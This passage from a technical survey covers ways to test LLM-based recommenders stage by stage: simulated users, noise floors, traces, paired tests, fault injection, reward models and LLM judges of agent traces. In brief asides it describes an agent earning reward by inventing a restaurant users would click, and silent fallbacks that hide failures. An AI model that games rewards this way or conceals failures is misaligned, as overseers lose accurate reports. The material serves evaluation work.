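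Narasimhan and Narasimhan then tried two more prompts on the 18 requests. In the ask-and-verify prompt, they told agents to ask, then propose their intended book and wait for the verdict. Success with hidden requirements rose to between 0.483 and 0.617, about level with the popularity script's 0.600. In the other prompt, they explained that a refusal means a hidden requirement exists and that a rejected book fails at least one requirement. This raised success to between 0.708 and 0.825, while the elimination script solved every request.

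Some of the original gap therefore arose because agents didn't know the rules of the exercise. The rest seems to come from how they searched, since even fully informed agents used rejections less systematically than a short elimination script. The simulated user also never quits after repeated rejections, so a wrong proposal carries little penalty. With a limit of three rejections, the fully informed agents succeeded on 38% to 60% of these requests and the script on 73%.

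### Choosing a question

In *τ-Rec-Books*, one question that names every field draws out everything the user is willing to say. A shopper is unlikely to answer a questionnaire before seeing a dessert, so a real system has to choose. Bai, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Ask to Be Sure*, choose the question that most reduces the model's uncertainty about what to recommend. They ask the model for five lists of five films, count how often each film appears and calculate the entropy

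H = −Σ p log₂ p,

where p is a film's share of the 25 places. If all five lists contain the same films, H is 2.32 bits. If all 25 films are different, it is 4.64. A question that takes the model from the second state to the first has gained 2.32 bits. The version they use for training also gives more weight to films near the top.

Training a small model, Llama-3.2-1B, to prefer messages with larger gains raised the rate at which it recommended the right film within five turns from 25.4% to 32.8% in simulated conversations based on ReDial. Training with a reward that included an LLM's rating of interactivity gave 30.0%. The reward for larger gains can be calculated without right answers, which a live service rarely has. But lower entropy, like list stability, does not show that the lists are right, so the system should still check its understanding with the user.

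Clarifying questions can help in ways that don't show up when a recommender is scored only on finding one known item. In *Memory-Aware Multi-Agent Architecture with LLM-based Orchestration for Conversational Recommendation*, de Castro, Silva and colleagues (2026) tested an electronics recommender with simulated shoppers, each with a particular product in mind. Letting the system ask questions raised the share of shoppers who accepted a recommendation from 37.6% to 57.9%, and adding a memory raised it to 66.5%. The share of conversations in which the system retrieved the exact product rose only from 50.7% to 51.6%.

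Not all of the extra acceptances show better understanding. The version with memory had more chances to show something acceptable, because it averaged 3.7 turns while the basic system had one. The simulated shopper also accepted matching products priced within 30% of the target, so it would accept a £26 dessert when the target cost £20. De Castro and colleagues warn that outdated memories can mislead the system, but they did not test a shopper whose preferences had changed.

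### What simulated users leave out

Most of these results depend on simulated users, which behave differently from people. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 LLM simulators with 451 people on the same 165 customer-service tasks. The simulators gave more information up front, objected less often when things went wrong and often rated the agent more favourably. If a simulated shopper mentions allergies unprompted, the test may not reveal that the agent never asks about them.

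*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) found that an agent's success rate varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which LLM simulated the user. Compared with real participants in four countries, simulated users made agents look worse on hard tasks and better on moderately difficult ones. Simulated users were the poorest substitutes for speakers of Indian English and African American Vernacular English, so a service tested only on simulators could miss failures that mainly affect those customers.

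The simulated user in *τ-Rec-Books* follows fixed rules, which avoids some of this variation, but nobody has validated it against people either. When LLMs played the user instead, the DeepSeek agent's success rate fell by 7 points with one LLM and 10 with the other, mostly because those users revealed less when asked. GPT-6.1 Sol still trailed DeepSeek with every user, so the agents' ranking was more stable than their scores.

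The user who never states a requirement is also an extreme case. Narasimhan and Narasimhan found that in ReDial's human conversations, people stated 36% of their first requirements about genre, era or origin unprompted, 52% in answer to a question and 12% only after seeing a suggestion. Failing to ask is therefore likely to matter more often in practice than failing to deduce what a user refuses to say, even though the second failure produced the lower scores.

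## How to test the process stage by stage

A recommender can suggest an almond tart to a shopper with a nut allergy because it lost the allergy information, because the product record is wrong, or because the request was worded unusually. A tester needs more than a single before-and-after comparison to find out which. The procedure below has seven steps: decide how the recommender should behave, repeat identical inputs, change one stage, record the trace, compare paired cases, substitute a correct intermediate result, and measure recovery.

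### Deciding what should happen

The tester first writes down how each planned change should affect the recommendations, because it is easy to justify any result afterwards. The tester can do this without knowing which film is best for a subscriber. The approach predates LLM recommenders. In *Beyond NDCG*, Chia, Tagliabue and colleagues (2021) released RecList, an open-source package for testing how recommenders behave, to supplement scores on held-out data.

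The table gives one invariance test and one responsiveness test for each stage of the film service.

| Stage | Perturbation | Expected behaviour | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | "Nothing gory" becomes "no gore, please" | Same list | RBO, compared with the noise floor |
| Prompt | "Nothing gory" becomes "nothing scary" | Scary films move down | Share of scary films in the top ten |
| Retrieval | Add irrelevant records to the retrieved text | Same list | Overlap of the top ten |
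| Retrieval | Correct a record that wrongly labels a film "mild" | The gory film drops out | Rank of that film |
| Reasoning | Reorder the inferred preferences | Same preferences used, same list | Change in films' scores |
| Reasoning | Remove a false "enjoys gore" from the preferences | Gory films move down | Average rank of gory films |
| Ranking | Shuffle the candidates | Same order | Kendall's tau and top-five overlap |
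| Ranking | Add a candidate that fits the request much better | The new film ranks near the top | Rank of the new film |
| Dialogue | The user says "Think again" | All constraints remain | Share of constraints still stored |
| Dialogue | The user says "Gore is fine after all" | The old constraint disappears | Share of later turns that use the new one |

Each stage needs both invariance and responsiveness tests, because a recommender that gave everyone the same ten popular films would pass most of the invariance tests. A recommender that ordered films at random would pass any responsiveness test that checked only whether the list had changed, so the test must also specify the direction of the change. Even then, random ordering would move the gory films down about half the time.

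Sometimes an agent should do something other than return a list. Lin and colleagues suggest removing or contradicting the evidence for a claim to see whether the agent declines to answer, asks a question or revises the claim. A recommender that reports its uncertainty should also report more of it when it loses useful information. *Towards Realistic Evaluation of Uncertainty Quantification for LLM-Based Recommender Systems* (2026) tests this with separate controls for the user's history and the item descriptions, and checks whether changes in uncertainty agree with changes in NDCG.

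The tester must also choose how large to make each change. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) uses graded levels, with tool failures rising from 5–10% of calls to 25–30%. Its levels for wording are harder to interpret because each adds a new kind of change, first synonyms, then distractors, then full paraphrases. If performance fell at the second level, the cause could be the distractors or the larger amount of change. Using more of one kind of change at each level would avoid this ambiguity.

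### Finding the noise floor

Next, the tester runs the unchanged input several times. *Paraphrase Brittleness in Production Retrieval-Augmented Commercial Recommendation* (2026) summarises research which found that rounding in the model's arithmetic can make an LLM answer the same prompt differently, even at temperature 0. The study itself found that paraphrasing a request caused more variation than rerunning it.

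The changed input needs repeated runs as well, since it may produce more variable lists than the original. Let B be the average distance between a list from the original prompt and one from the changed prompt. Let W₁ and W₂ be the average distances between repeated lists from the original and changed prompts respectively. The change beyond ordinary variation is then

excess change = B − (W₁ + W₂)/2.

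With invented values of 0.31 for B, 0.20 for W₁ and 0.26 for W₂, the excess of B over the mean of W₁ and W₂ is 0.08. Ten runs of a prompt give 45 pairs of lists for estimating its W. Alternating the two prompts is best because the load on the provider's servers can affect the output and may vary during the day.

Each stage has its own noise floor. A tester can separate the reranker's variation from the retriever's by saving one set of candidates and rerunning only the reranker. The noise floor can also differ between outputs of the same stage. In *EchoTrace*, Park, Lee and Lee (2026) had an LLM infer profiles of film users twice from identical inputs. The inferred age changed for 21% of users, the occupation for 15% and the gender for 2%. If removing one film from the history changed the inferred age for a fifth of users, that would be no more than chance variation, but the same result for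 gender would be a large effect.

### Changing one stage and recording the trace

The tester can now change one stage and hold the others fixed. For example, to test how the LLM reads a film's description, the tester edits the description after the retriever has selected the film, so the edit cannot affect the selection.

Following the effect through the system requires a trace, the record of one episode's inputs, retrieved material, tool calls, stored state and outputs. In their 2026 roadmap for recommender agents, Lin and colleagues write the trace of a conversation with T turns as a trajectory:

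τ = (u₁, s₁, a₁, o₁, y₁, …, u_T, s_T, a_T, o_T, y_T).

At each turn, u is the user's input, s is the state of the system or its environment, a is the agent's action, o is what a tool or memory returned, and y is the output the user sees. NDCG mainly scores the list in the last output, y_T, but if the system loses a user's request for "nothing gory", the loss is visible in s from the turn where it happened.

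Lin and colleagues propose scoring the trajectory with a vector, m(τ), of eight measurements: usefulness of the recommendations, interaction quality, quality of the generated text, grounding in evidence, use of tools and planning, memory, safety and cost. Keeping them separate prevents a good ranking score from cancelling out a poor memory score. The relevant measurements depend on the system. For example, a recommender that retrieves text but has no memory needs a grounding score but no memory score.

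The roadmap is a survey and has no experiment showing that these measurements detect faults that simpler scores miss. But its reporting checklist is immediately useful. It includes the model version, the candidate set, the number of repeated runs, the age of the retrieved data, and the rules for updating memory.

Reading a trace does not always reveal the cause of a failure. *RecToolBench* (2026), a test of how recommender agents use tools, classified traces by the errors they contained. In 7.7% the agent stopped too early, and in 0.9% it took extra steps involving irrelevant tools or candidates. Another 18.5% had no obvious error, including correct runs and failures with causes outside the classification. LLMs are also poor at diagnosing failures from traces. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) reports that the best accuracy at identifying the failing step is about 14% on Who&When, a benchmark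 of failed agent runs.

### Comparing paired cases

A paired test gives the same user, candidates and settings to both versions and changes only the stage in question. The tester then calculates each user's change before averaging, which removes most of the differences between easy and hard requests. If scores have a standard deviation σ in both versions and a correlation ρ between them, the standard error of the mean change over n users is

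σ × √(2(1 − ρ)/n).

With a correlation of 0.8, an unpaired test would need five times as many users in each version to be equally precise.

When a test changes several settings, it is easy to lose the pairing between each result and its baseline. In an experiment on rewriting product listings, *E-GEO* (2025) kept the rewritten text fixed and measured the ranking before and after the rewrite at each reranker temperature, so every improvement had its own baseline. The experiment dropped queries that produced an unreadable ranking, leaving 190 to 197 of 200. That is reasonable for measuring a product's change in rank, but a robustness test should count unreadable outputs as failures, because the perturbation may have caused them.

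Pairing can also show which users benefit from a more complicated system. In *The Future is Agentic*, Yousefi Maragheh and Deldjoo (2025) gave a single LLM call and several multi-agent systems the same shopping histories and candidates. In this pilot study, the single call offered the best trade-off for a representative sample of users, while multiple agents helped mainly when a user's history was very diverse.

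### Substituting a correct intermediate result

The most direct way to check a stage suspected of failing is to replace its output with a correct one. *CausalFlow* (2026) applies the replace-and-rerun test, described earlier for reasoning, to an agent's tool calls as well. It counts a step as responsible if replacing it changes the final outcome.

Suppose the film service recommends gory films and the trace contains the stored request "tense". The tester changes this to "tense, nothing gory" and reruns the later stages ten times, and nine of the resulting lists contain no gory films. The tester should also rerun those stages ten times with the original request, because rerunning alone can change the result. If six of those lists contain no gory films either, most of the apparent repair came from running the system again, and the remaining difference, nine compared with six, could easily be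 chance. *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation* (2026) describes an existing method, ReplayRCA, that includes this control, a rerun of the original action known as a placebo.

The tester can rerun the process, correcting the output of one more stage each time. If a correct set of candidates fixes the final list, the retriever's output was a problem. If it doesn't, the tester keeps those candidates and also corrects the inferred preferences. These corrections must not reveal the answer. If someone who knows that the hidden film is *Zodiac* rewrites the profile as "likes films about unsolved murders", the score will rise even if the original profile was accurate.

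The result also depends on the kind of substitution. *Knowledge-Based Zero-Replay Debugging of Multi-Agent LLM Traces* (2026) identifies decisive steps by deleting them, and acknowledges that correcting or rerouting them would give different results. Deleting the stored request "tense" could make the recommendations worse, which would suggest that the system needs this information. Correcting the request could make them better, which would suggest that the information is incomplete.

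### Measuring recovery and silent fallback

A recommender can also fail and then recover. To measure recovery, the tester introduces a fault, such as a failed search, at a known point and records whether the system detects it, whether the final list is right, and how many extra turns or tool calls the recovery takes.

The final list alone can be misleading. Suppose the service's search tool times out, and a backup program returns the most popular films without reporting the failure. Lin and colleagues warn that such a silent fallback may look reliable even though the system is no longer using the agent the researchers meant to test. In an invented example, if the agent's NDCG is 0.30 and the backup's is 0.28, a fallback on one request in five lowers the average only to 0.296. The researchers should therefore report how often the fallback occurs and score those requests separately.

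A tool can also fail without triggering any fallback. *Beyond Clumsy Agentic Tool Calling* (2026) describes monitors for tool outputs that have the expected format but break a rule about what the result should be. For example, a search for films under two hours might return a correctly formatted list of three-hour films. Counting error messages would miss this, so a program has to check the returned films against the request.

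*Beyond Function Calling* (2026) tested general-purpose agents and found that they retried the same tool after 44% to 76% of failures. It compared ordinary runs with fault-free runs and with runs in which the agent received a hint or more computing time, and concluded that agents mainly struggled to diagnose the fault. A recommender test could use the same comparison. If telling the agent that its search results are out of date restores the recommendations, the agent can recover but failed to notice the problem.

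Such messages do not always help. *AgentFaultBench* (Gupta, 2026) tested agents that used GitLab, a system for managing software projects, and checked the resulting files and records as well as the final response. Compared with a neutral reminder, advice about recovery changed the success rate by −8.3, 0.0 and +1.1 percentage points in three comparisons. In a later study on six other tasks, revised advice raised the number of successes from 142 to 161 out of 192.

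### When two faults occur together

Testing one fault at a time can miss damage that arises only when faults combine. The following success rates are invented to illustrate this.

| | Clean retrieval | Corrupted retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| Original wording | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Reworded request | 0.55 | 0.35 |

Rewording alone costs 0.05 and corrupted retrieval alone costs 0.10. If the losses simply added up, success with both faults would be 0.45. The actual rate is 0.35, so the combination costs another 0.10. This is the interaction between the faults:

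(0.60 − 0.35) − (0.60 − 0.55) − (0.60 − 0.50) = 0.10.

One-at-a-time tests don't measure the bottom-right cell, so they can't detect this loss however many users they include. This interaction could occur if the model normally uses the request to reject a false record, but does so less reliably when the wording is unfamiliar. Multiplying the losses instead of adding them would predict 0.458, which is still far too high.

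Two faults can also harm some of the same people, which makes the combined loss smaller than the sum of the separate losses. If everyone harmed by the rewording would also be harmed by the corrupted retrieval, success with both faults might be 0.50.

An interaction belongs to both faults, so there is no single correct way to divide it. Shah uses Shapley values, which average each fault's effect over every order in which the faults could be added. Rewording causes a loss of 0.05 if it is added first and 0.15 if it is added second, for an average of 0.10. Corrupted retrieval causes a loss of 0.10 if it is added first and 0.20 if it is added second, for an average of 0.15. The two averages add up to the full loss of 0.25. Shah tested the method on artificial systems with known causes, where it divided responsibility between two interacting steps almost exactly as expected.

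An operator deciding what to repair needs to know how much each fix would raise success when both faults are present. Fixing the retrieval raises it from 0.35 to 0.55, while making the system robust to the rewording raises it only to 0.50.

Testing every combination of faults soon requires many runs. Five faults that can each be present or absent produce 32 conditions. Testing only the clean system, each fault alone and each pair reduces this to 16 conditions. It catches every interaction between two faults but misses those that require three or more.

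### Reporting uncertainty, individual users and the worst cases

Estimating an interaction precisely takes many requests. If each cell in the example used its own set of 200 requests, the 95% confidence interval for the interaction would run from about −0.04 to 0.24, so the result could be noise. Narrowing the margin to ±0.05 would take nearly 1,500 requests per cell. Using the same requests in all four cells usually reduces the number needed.

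A bootstrap gives a suitable interval for a paired test. The tester draws users at random with replacement, recalculates the result, repeats this several thousand times and takes the middle 95% of the results as the interval. All the runs for one user must stay together, because ten runs for one person provide less information than one run for each of ten people.

Missing results also add uncertainty. In Gupta's later study, the outcome of one run with advice was unknown. The gain is 9.90 percentage points if that run failed and 10.42 if it succeeded. This range accounts only for the missing result, so it does not replace a confidence interval.

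The report should also count how many users gained and how many lost. In the example, the 5-point loss from rewording could mean that 5 users in 100 got worse recommendations, or that 25 got worse recommendations and 20 got better ones. Following the same users through all four cells would show who failed only when both faults were present. If neither fault ever helped anyone, that group would include at least 10 users in 100.

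To estimate losses among the worst-affected users, the tester can use half of each user's repeated runs to identify the 10% of users with the largest losses, then measure those users' losses on the other half. Using separate runs keeps losses that were large by chance from inflating the estimate.

Rare but serious failures should be counted separately because averaging can hide them. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score for this reason. A grocery service should likewise report how often it offers nuts to someone with a nut allergy, however good its other recommendations are. If it finds no such failures in 300 independent conversations, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as about 1%.

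### Generated profiles, rankings and repeated cycles

*EchoTrace* measures each stage of recommenders that learn from their own suggestions. Park and colleagues tested three systems on films, books and Yelp businesses. GPT-4o generates user and item profiles in the first system and artificial training data in the second. In the third, OPT-6.7B, an old open-weight model, recommends items directly.

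The tests began with the generated content. On the film data, where users had stated their occupation, age and gender, the inferred occupation was wrong for 93% of users, the age for 74% and the gender for 25%. GPT-4o described many users as film critics, an occupation not in the dataset. The inferred occupation changed in only 15% of repeated runs, so most of these errors were consistent, and a test that only repeated the inference would have missed them.

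In the ranking phase, 4.1% of the third system's film recommendations were invalid, compared with 7.4% for books and 13.1% for businesses. Many of the invalid recommendations were titles or names that do not exist. The two systems that used GPT-4o recommended more popular items than users had chosen.

Park and colleagues then simulated five recommendation cycles, each time adding the recommended items to the data as if users had chosen them and retraining the system. On films, the third system's recall fell by up to 6.2% between the first and last cycles. When they replaced half the added recommendations with users' real choices, recall rose by 23.7%. This comparison is an intervention, so it is stronger evidence than the errors observed in each phase. But the real choices also add information about users' tastes, so the improvement does not come only from removing the system's own suggestions.

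They also report that two groups of users moved apart in the third system's internal representation, from a distance of 3.73 to 9.29. This increase partly results from how the researchers chose the groups. They defined them by their positions in the final cycle and then traced them backwards, and groups chosen for being far apart at the end will tend to be closer earlier. The groups separated much less in a conventional recommender tested the same way, so the procedure probably does not explain the whole increase.

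The wrong profiles could not have caused the invalid titles, because the two came from different systems. To connect the stages, Park and colleagues could have corrected the profiles, rerun the system that produced them and measured the change in its recommendations.

### Measures of agent reliability

Rabanser and colleagues tested agents built on 15 models using 12 measures of consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. The agents performed general assistant and customer-service tasks, not recommendation. They attempted each task five times, at temperature 0 where the model supported it, and again with five paraphrases. In separate tests, tools failed with 20% probability or returned data in altered formats. The agents also rated their own confidence, and the researchers compared these ratings with the agents' actual success.

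Most models handled tool failures and altered formats well, but their sensitivity to paraphrases varied widely. On repeated runs, agents tended to choose similar kinds of action but in a different order. A recommender might, for example, check a film's age rating before its running time on one run and after it on the next, which may not matter. Reliability improved only slightly over 24 months of model releases, although accuracy rose substantially.

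These measures cover more of the process than an accuracy drop does, but they don't locate faults. The robustness scores each cover one kind of disturbance, so they leave out interactions between disturbances. Some of the estimates are also imprecise. The customer-service test used only 26 tasks, because an earlier audit had found errors in the other 24, so each task accounts for almost four percentage points.

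### What RecRM-Bench evaluates

*RecRM-Bench* (Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead tests the models that score a recommender's responses. Developers use these reward models to train agents, so flawed scoring can lead to flawed recommendations. The data come from Meituan, a Chinese platform for restaurants, hotels and other local services, and cover four abilities. The first three are judging whether a response follows instructions, is factually consistent, and recommends items relevant to the request. The fourth is predicting how the user will behave. Only about 37,000 of the roughly one million entries concern the first three.

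To build the instruction test, the researchers took 2,000 responses that followed every rule and had an LLM rewrite them into 6,422 versions that each broke exactly one rule, so the expected effect of each change was known in advance. Three LLM judges gave the original responses an average score of 4.45 and the altered ones 2.45.

The table compares two general-purpose LLMs with models trained on the dataset. Guessing would give an AUC of 50%.

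| Task and measure | GPT-4.1 | LongCat-Flash-Chat | Trained models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction following, accuracy | 55.5% | 64.8% | 72.7% |
| Factual consistency, accuracy | 63.0% | 67.3% | 70.7% |
| Relevance, accuracy | 79.3% | 73.2% | 89.4% |
| Item ranking, AUC | 51.3% | 54.9% | 86.3% |
| User behaviour, AUC | 49.3% | 52.2% | 81.5% |

The general-purpose models scored close to chance on the last two tasks. The factual results are also weaker than they look, because about 65% of the responses in that dataset contain no factual error. If the test set is similar, a model that approved every response would be right about 65% of the time. GPT-4.1 supplied most of the relevance labels, so its lead over the other untrained models on relevance may partly reflect agreement with its own labels.

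Zeng and colleagues combine the scores in a fixed order when they train an agent. A response that breaks the instructions or contains a factual error gets no reward. For other responses, predicted clicks count only if the items are relevant enough. This order prevents the agent from earning a reward by inventing a restaurant that users would click on, which it could do if the scores were averaged.

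The reward includes a score for the candidates that the agent's tools return. The rest depends on the final response. The researchers deliberately do not score the sequence of tool calls, so an agent that called the wrong tool, or silently fell back to a generic ranker, could still earn the full reward if its response passed the other checks.

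## Whether process measures can be trusted

Testing every stage takes many more runs than comparing two accuracy scores, and the results can still mislead. A system can consistently give wrong recommendations, different lists can be equally good, and a recorded explanation may not have influenced the choice. Even an accurate diagnostic may add work without improving any decision.

### Stable but wrong

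A recommender that gives every subscriber the same ten popular films has perfect list stability. Its list stays the same when a subscriber rewords a request or when the candidates are shuffled, but it also stays the same when the subscriber replaces "nothing gory" with "gore is fine".

In *Do Evidence-Reading Diagnostics Improve Interface Selection in Small LLM Recommenders?*, Chen and Li (2026) included a ranking by popularity alone as a baseline. Each request had eight candidates, the one the user later chose and seven others of similar past popularity. Over four datasets, the popularity ranking averaged an NDCG@5 of 0.370, while a random order would score 0.369. BPR, a conventional recommender that learns from past choices, scored 0.559.

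Popularity did this badly because the candidates were about equally popular. In an ordinary test, where many hidden films are hits, the same recommender could look both stable and accurate, and only a responsiveness test would expose it. Three other recommenders would each fail a different test:

| Recommender | Stable when reworded | Responds to a new request | Accurate on past choices |
|---|---|---|---|
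| SASRec, using only the viewing history | Yes | No | Yes |
| A good reranker at a high temperature | No | Yes | Yes, on average |
| Films that meet the request, in alphabetical order | Yes | Yes | No |

Intermediate steps can be both stable and wrong. In the *EchoTrace* experiment, for example, GPT-4o repeatedly identified ordinary users as film critics. Stability is therefore worth reporting only alongside accuracy and responsiveness.

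### Equally good lists and unreliable explanations

Suppose one run recommends *Heat* and *Zodiac*, the next recommends *Collateral* and *The Fugitive*, and all four films suit the subscriber. The lists share no films, but neither is wrong. NDCG can't show that they are equally good, because it is calculated here from the rank of a single hidden film.

Someone would have to rate every film on both lists. *User Preference Induction with LLMs for Offline Top-N Recommendation Evaluation* (2026) uses an LLM to fill in missing ratings and keeps the human ratings where they exist. It also points out that people are inconsistent when they rate the same item twice, so even human ratings can't separate lists of nearly equal quality. It takes less work to decide in advance which differences count, such as a gory film after a request for "nothing gory". Swapping one suitable thriller for another would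 then not count.

The earlier experiments with deleted claims showed that a stated reason may have little influence on the ranking, and only an intervention can show whether it had any. This objection applies less to other parts of a trace. For example, if the retriever filters on a stored "no gore" field, that field affects the list regardless of the reasons the model gives.

### Do evidence-reading tests improve a choice?

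Chen and Li asked whether a diagnostic helps with a practical decision, namely how to give an LLM information about what similar users chose. They compared three options, which they call interfaces:

- The history prompt lists the user's eight most recent items and the eight candidates.
- The community-evidence prompt adds the number of people, out of 64 with similar histories, who chose each candidate.
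- Fusion leaves these counts out of the prompt. It combines the model's history-only score with the score of a conventional recommender based on similar users.

They tested six small models, with 1.5 to 4 billion parameters, on films, musical instruments, short videos and music artists, with 3,426 test users. To reduce position bias, they showed each set of candidates in four rotations and averaged each item's probability over them. The first rotation listed the candidates in a fixed order, and the others moved the first two, four or six to the end.

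The community evidence raised NDCG@5 from 0.456 to 0.523. As a control, Chen and Li kept the same prompt but took the counts from randomly chosen users who were about as active. This lowered the score to 0.423, so the gain came from the content of the evidence and not from the longer prompt. The random counts did worse than no counts, which suggests that the models relied on them even though they were uninformative.

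The diagnostic tested whether a model could read such counts, for example by having it identify the candidate with the most support when the counts were written as digits, words or rows of records. On 512 artificial cases, accuracy ranged from 26.2% to 71.5%. Some errors came from response biases. When comparing two candidates, Qwen3-4B chose the first one 95% of the time, and Gemma-3-4B got none of the 54 ties right.

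Chen and Li then trained a selector to choose an interface for each request by predicting how much the community evidence or fusion would improve NDCG. The basic version used observable facts, such as the support counts, and six extra prompts that measured stability under new wordings and rotations. The augmented version also used six evidence-reading prompts.

| Method | NDCG@5 | LLM prompts per request |
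|---|---|---|
| History prompt | 0.456 | 4 |
| Community-evidence prompt | 0.523 | 4 |
| Fusion | 0.549 | Up to 4 |
| Fixed choice for each model and dataset | 0.552 | Up to 4 |
| Basic selector | 0.545 | 14 |
| Augmented selector | 0.543 | 20 |
| BPR | 0.559 | 0 |
| Best interface for each request, chosen with hindsight | 0.678 | Not applicable |

Adding the reading tests changed NDCG by −0.0019, with a 95% interval from −0.0046 to 0.0004. Chen and Li had set 0.005 as the smallest improvement of practical value, so the result did not meet their criterion. The reading tests changed the choice of interface in 22.9% of cases. The new choice improved NDCG in 4.3% of all cases, lowered it in 4.8% and made no difference in 13.9%.

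Both selectors also did worse than using one interface for every request, chosen for each model and dataset on separate development data. Chen and Li added this comparison after the original analysis, and the fixed interface had no advantage in the share of requests where the right item ranked first. The stability prompts did not clearly help either, raising NDCG by 0.0022 over observable facts alone, with an interval that just includes zero.

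The hindsight score suggests that a better selector was possible, although part of that gap is unpredictable luck. One possible reason for the failure is that comparing visible numbers is a different skill from predicting someone's taste. Gemma had the best reading accuracy but the largest loss from adding the reading tests. The data also limited what a selector could gain, because for 840 of the 1,000 musical-instrument users, none of the similar users had chosen any of the candidates.

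### What the negative result refutes

The experiment is good evidence that these reading tests, used in this selector, do not improve recommendations by a useful amount. It does not show that their effect is zero, because only two of the four datasets had 90% intervals entirely within 0.005 of zero. A different selector might do better. Chen and Li suggest, but did not test, one that keeps the fixed interface unless the predicted gain from switching exceeds a set margin.

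The result also doesn't rule out other uses for a diagnostic. A developer could repair Qwen's tendency to choose the first answer, even if measuring it doesn't help to choose an interface for each request. But the chance that a measure might someday be useful is a poor reason to run it on every request. An operator would be right to drop a measure that repeatedly failed to predict failures, locate faults or improve decisions across several models and tasks.

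### Does uncertainty follow the damage?

If a recommender's uncertainty rose whenever its evidence got worse, the rise could warn the operator even when the right answer was unknown. *Towards Realistic Evaluation of Uncertainty Quantification for LLM-Based Recommender Systems* tested eight uncertainty measures on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, using 1,000 requests each from news, book, film and Yelp business data. Each model ranked 20 candidates, and the measures did not alter the ranking.

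The researchers first tested whether uncertainty was higher when the hidden item had missed the top ten. The best measure for Llama had an AUC of 0.628, where 0.5 is chance. It used a separate prompt that asked for a single item, and added up the probability the model gave to items outside its own top ten. The same measure scored 0.447 on Qwen, worse than chance. Qwen's best measure, which averaged the model's probabilities over five candidate orders, scored 0.559. An operator therefore can't choose an uncertainty measure on one model and assume it will work on another.

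Next, they made two kinds of controlled change. One cut histories of up to 50 items to the most recent 1, 3, 5 or 10. The other removed one field, such as the title or description, from all the candidates. For each request, they calculated how much NDCG@10 fell on average under each kind of change, and checked whether uncertainty rose more under the kind that lowered NDCG@10 more.

Shortening the history raised Llama's NDCG more often than it lowered it (49.5% of requests against 33.9%), as did removing item text (38.8% against 35.4%). This is partly because 46.1% of Llama's original rankings simply followed the order of the candidates in the prompt, or its reverse. On books, cutting the history to one item reduced the share of such rankings from 29.6% to 7.1%.

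The main analysis counted every gain as zero, and a further analysis counted both gains and losses. The table gives the AUC for identifying the more damaging change on Llama.

| Signal | Losses only | Gains and losses |
|---|---|---|
| Rise in uncertainty, seven measures | 0.503 to 0.531 | 0.506 to 0.548 |
| Change in the top-ten set | 0.675 | 0.496 |
| Kendall distance between the lists | 0.692 | 0.504 |
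| RBO distance between the lists | 0.692 | 0.505 |

Uncertainty barely tracked changes in NDCG in either analysis. The change in the top-ten set, which the researchers count as the eighth uncertainty measure, did better when the analysis counted only losses, but so did simple distances between the lists. They did better partly because NDCG can't fall if the list stays the same. Distance doesn't show whether the list got better or worse, so the advantage disappears when the analysis also counts gains.

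These results cover only two small models and two kinds of change, so they do not rule out a useful warning signal for other models or changes. But they show that a measure that takes longer to compute can be worse. Generating five extra rankings per request took about 122 hours for 45,163 Llama rankings, compared with 8 hours for the measures that needed one short prompt. Disagreement among the five rankings detected failures with an AUC of only 0.533.

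### When another model judges the trace

A busy service produces more traces than people can read, so another LLM usually has to judge them. In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) tested such judges on 400 customer-service traces, 100 without faults and 300 with one planted fault each, drawn from six types. In one type, the agent issued a refund without checking whether the customer was eligible. Four of the types left the final reply unchanged.

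A 14-billion-parameter Qwen model that was given only the request and the reply flagged 34% to 76% of those hidden faults, depending on the type. It could not have detected them, because its input was identical in the matching fault-free runs, which it flagged just as often. Mohammadi therefore recommends paired discrimination, the share of faulty runs a judge flags minus the share of matching fault-free runs it flags. The table covers all six types, but its last column omits faults whose matching run the judge had not assessed.

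| Judge | Faults flagged | Fault-free runs flagged | Paired discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14B model, reply only | 61.3% | 33.0% | 0.163 |
| 14B model, checking every step | 85.7% | 0.0% | 0.829 |
| 8B model, checking every step | 99.0% | 100.0% | −0.012 |

The 8B model found nearly every fault by flagging nearly everything. Results depended on the instructions as well as the input. When the 14B model received every step but was told to judge only the reply, its paired discrimination on the hidden faults was 0.69, compared with 1.00 when the prompt told it to check each step. Even then, it often missed false statements in the reply. Nearly all its successes came from one of the four invented promises, and it flagged the other three only once in 42 cases.

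Planted faults may also be easier to detect than natural ones. The step-checking judge flagged 44 of 50 planted cases in which the agent stopped too early, but only 6 of 13 cases in which a real agent did so.

Judges are sensitive to wording for the same reasons as recommenders. *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (Feng, Meng and colleagues, 2026) separates the effect of rewording a judge's prompt from ordinary variation between calls. Lowering the temperature of Qwen3.6-27B from 1 to 0 reduced the measure of variation between calls from 0.354 to 0.006, but raised the measure of the wording effect from 0.011 to 0.054. Suppose one wording makes the judge lean slightly towards list A and another makes it lean slightly towards list B. At a high temperature, both wordings produce mixed verdicts. At zero, the judge always selects the list that the wording favours, so its verdict is repeatable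 but depends entirely on which wording the tester used.

Small additions to the prompt can also change how strict a judge is. In *Automatic multimodal UX improvement recommendations from LLM agent user simulations* (2026), GPT-5.4 approved too many suggestions for improving websites. Adding one sentence that asked for conservative judgments raised its agreement with people, measured by Cohen's kappa, from 0.40 to 0.48. Kappa is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, and experts averaged 0.72 with each other. *LLM-as-a-Judge for Reliable and Explainable Offline Evaluation in Top-K Recommendation* (2026) tells its judge to reject items by default. Such a rule can change a recommender's score even when its lists stay the same.

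Using several judges helps less than it seems to, because they make some of the same mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten LLM judges. For n judges with an average correlation ρ, the equivalent number of independent judges is about

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ),

which gives 10/2.89, or about 3.5. In up to 28% of their comparisons, one system was significantly better only if the analysis ignored the shared errors. A different kind of judge may not solve the problem. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors between LLMs and models built specifically for scoring.

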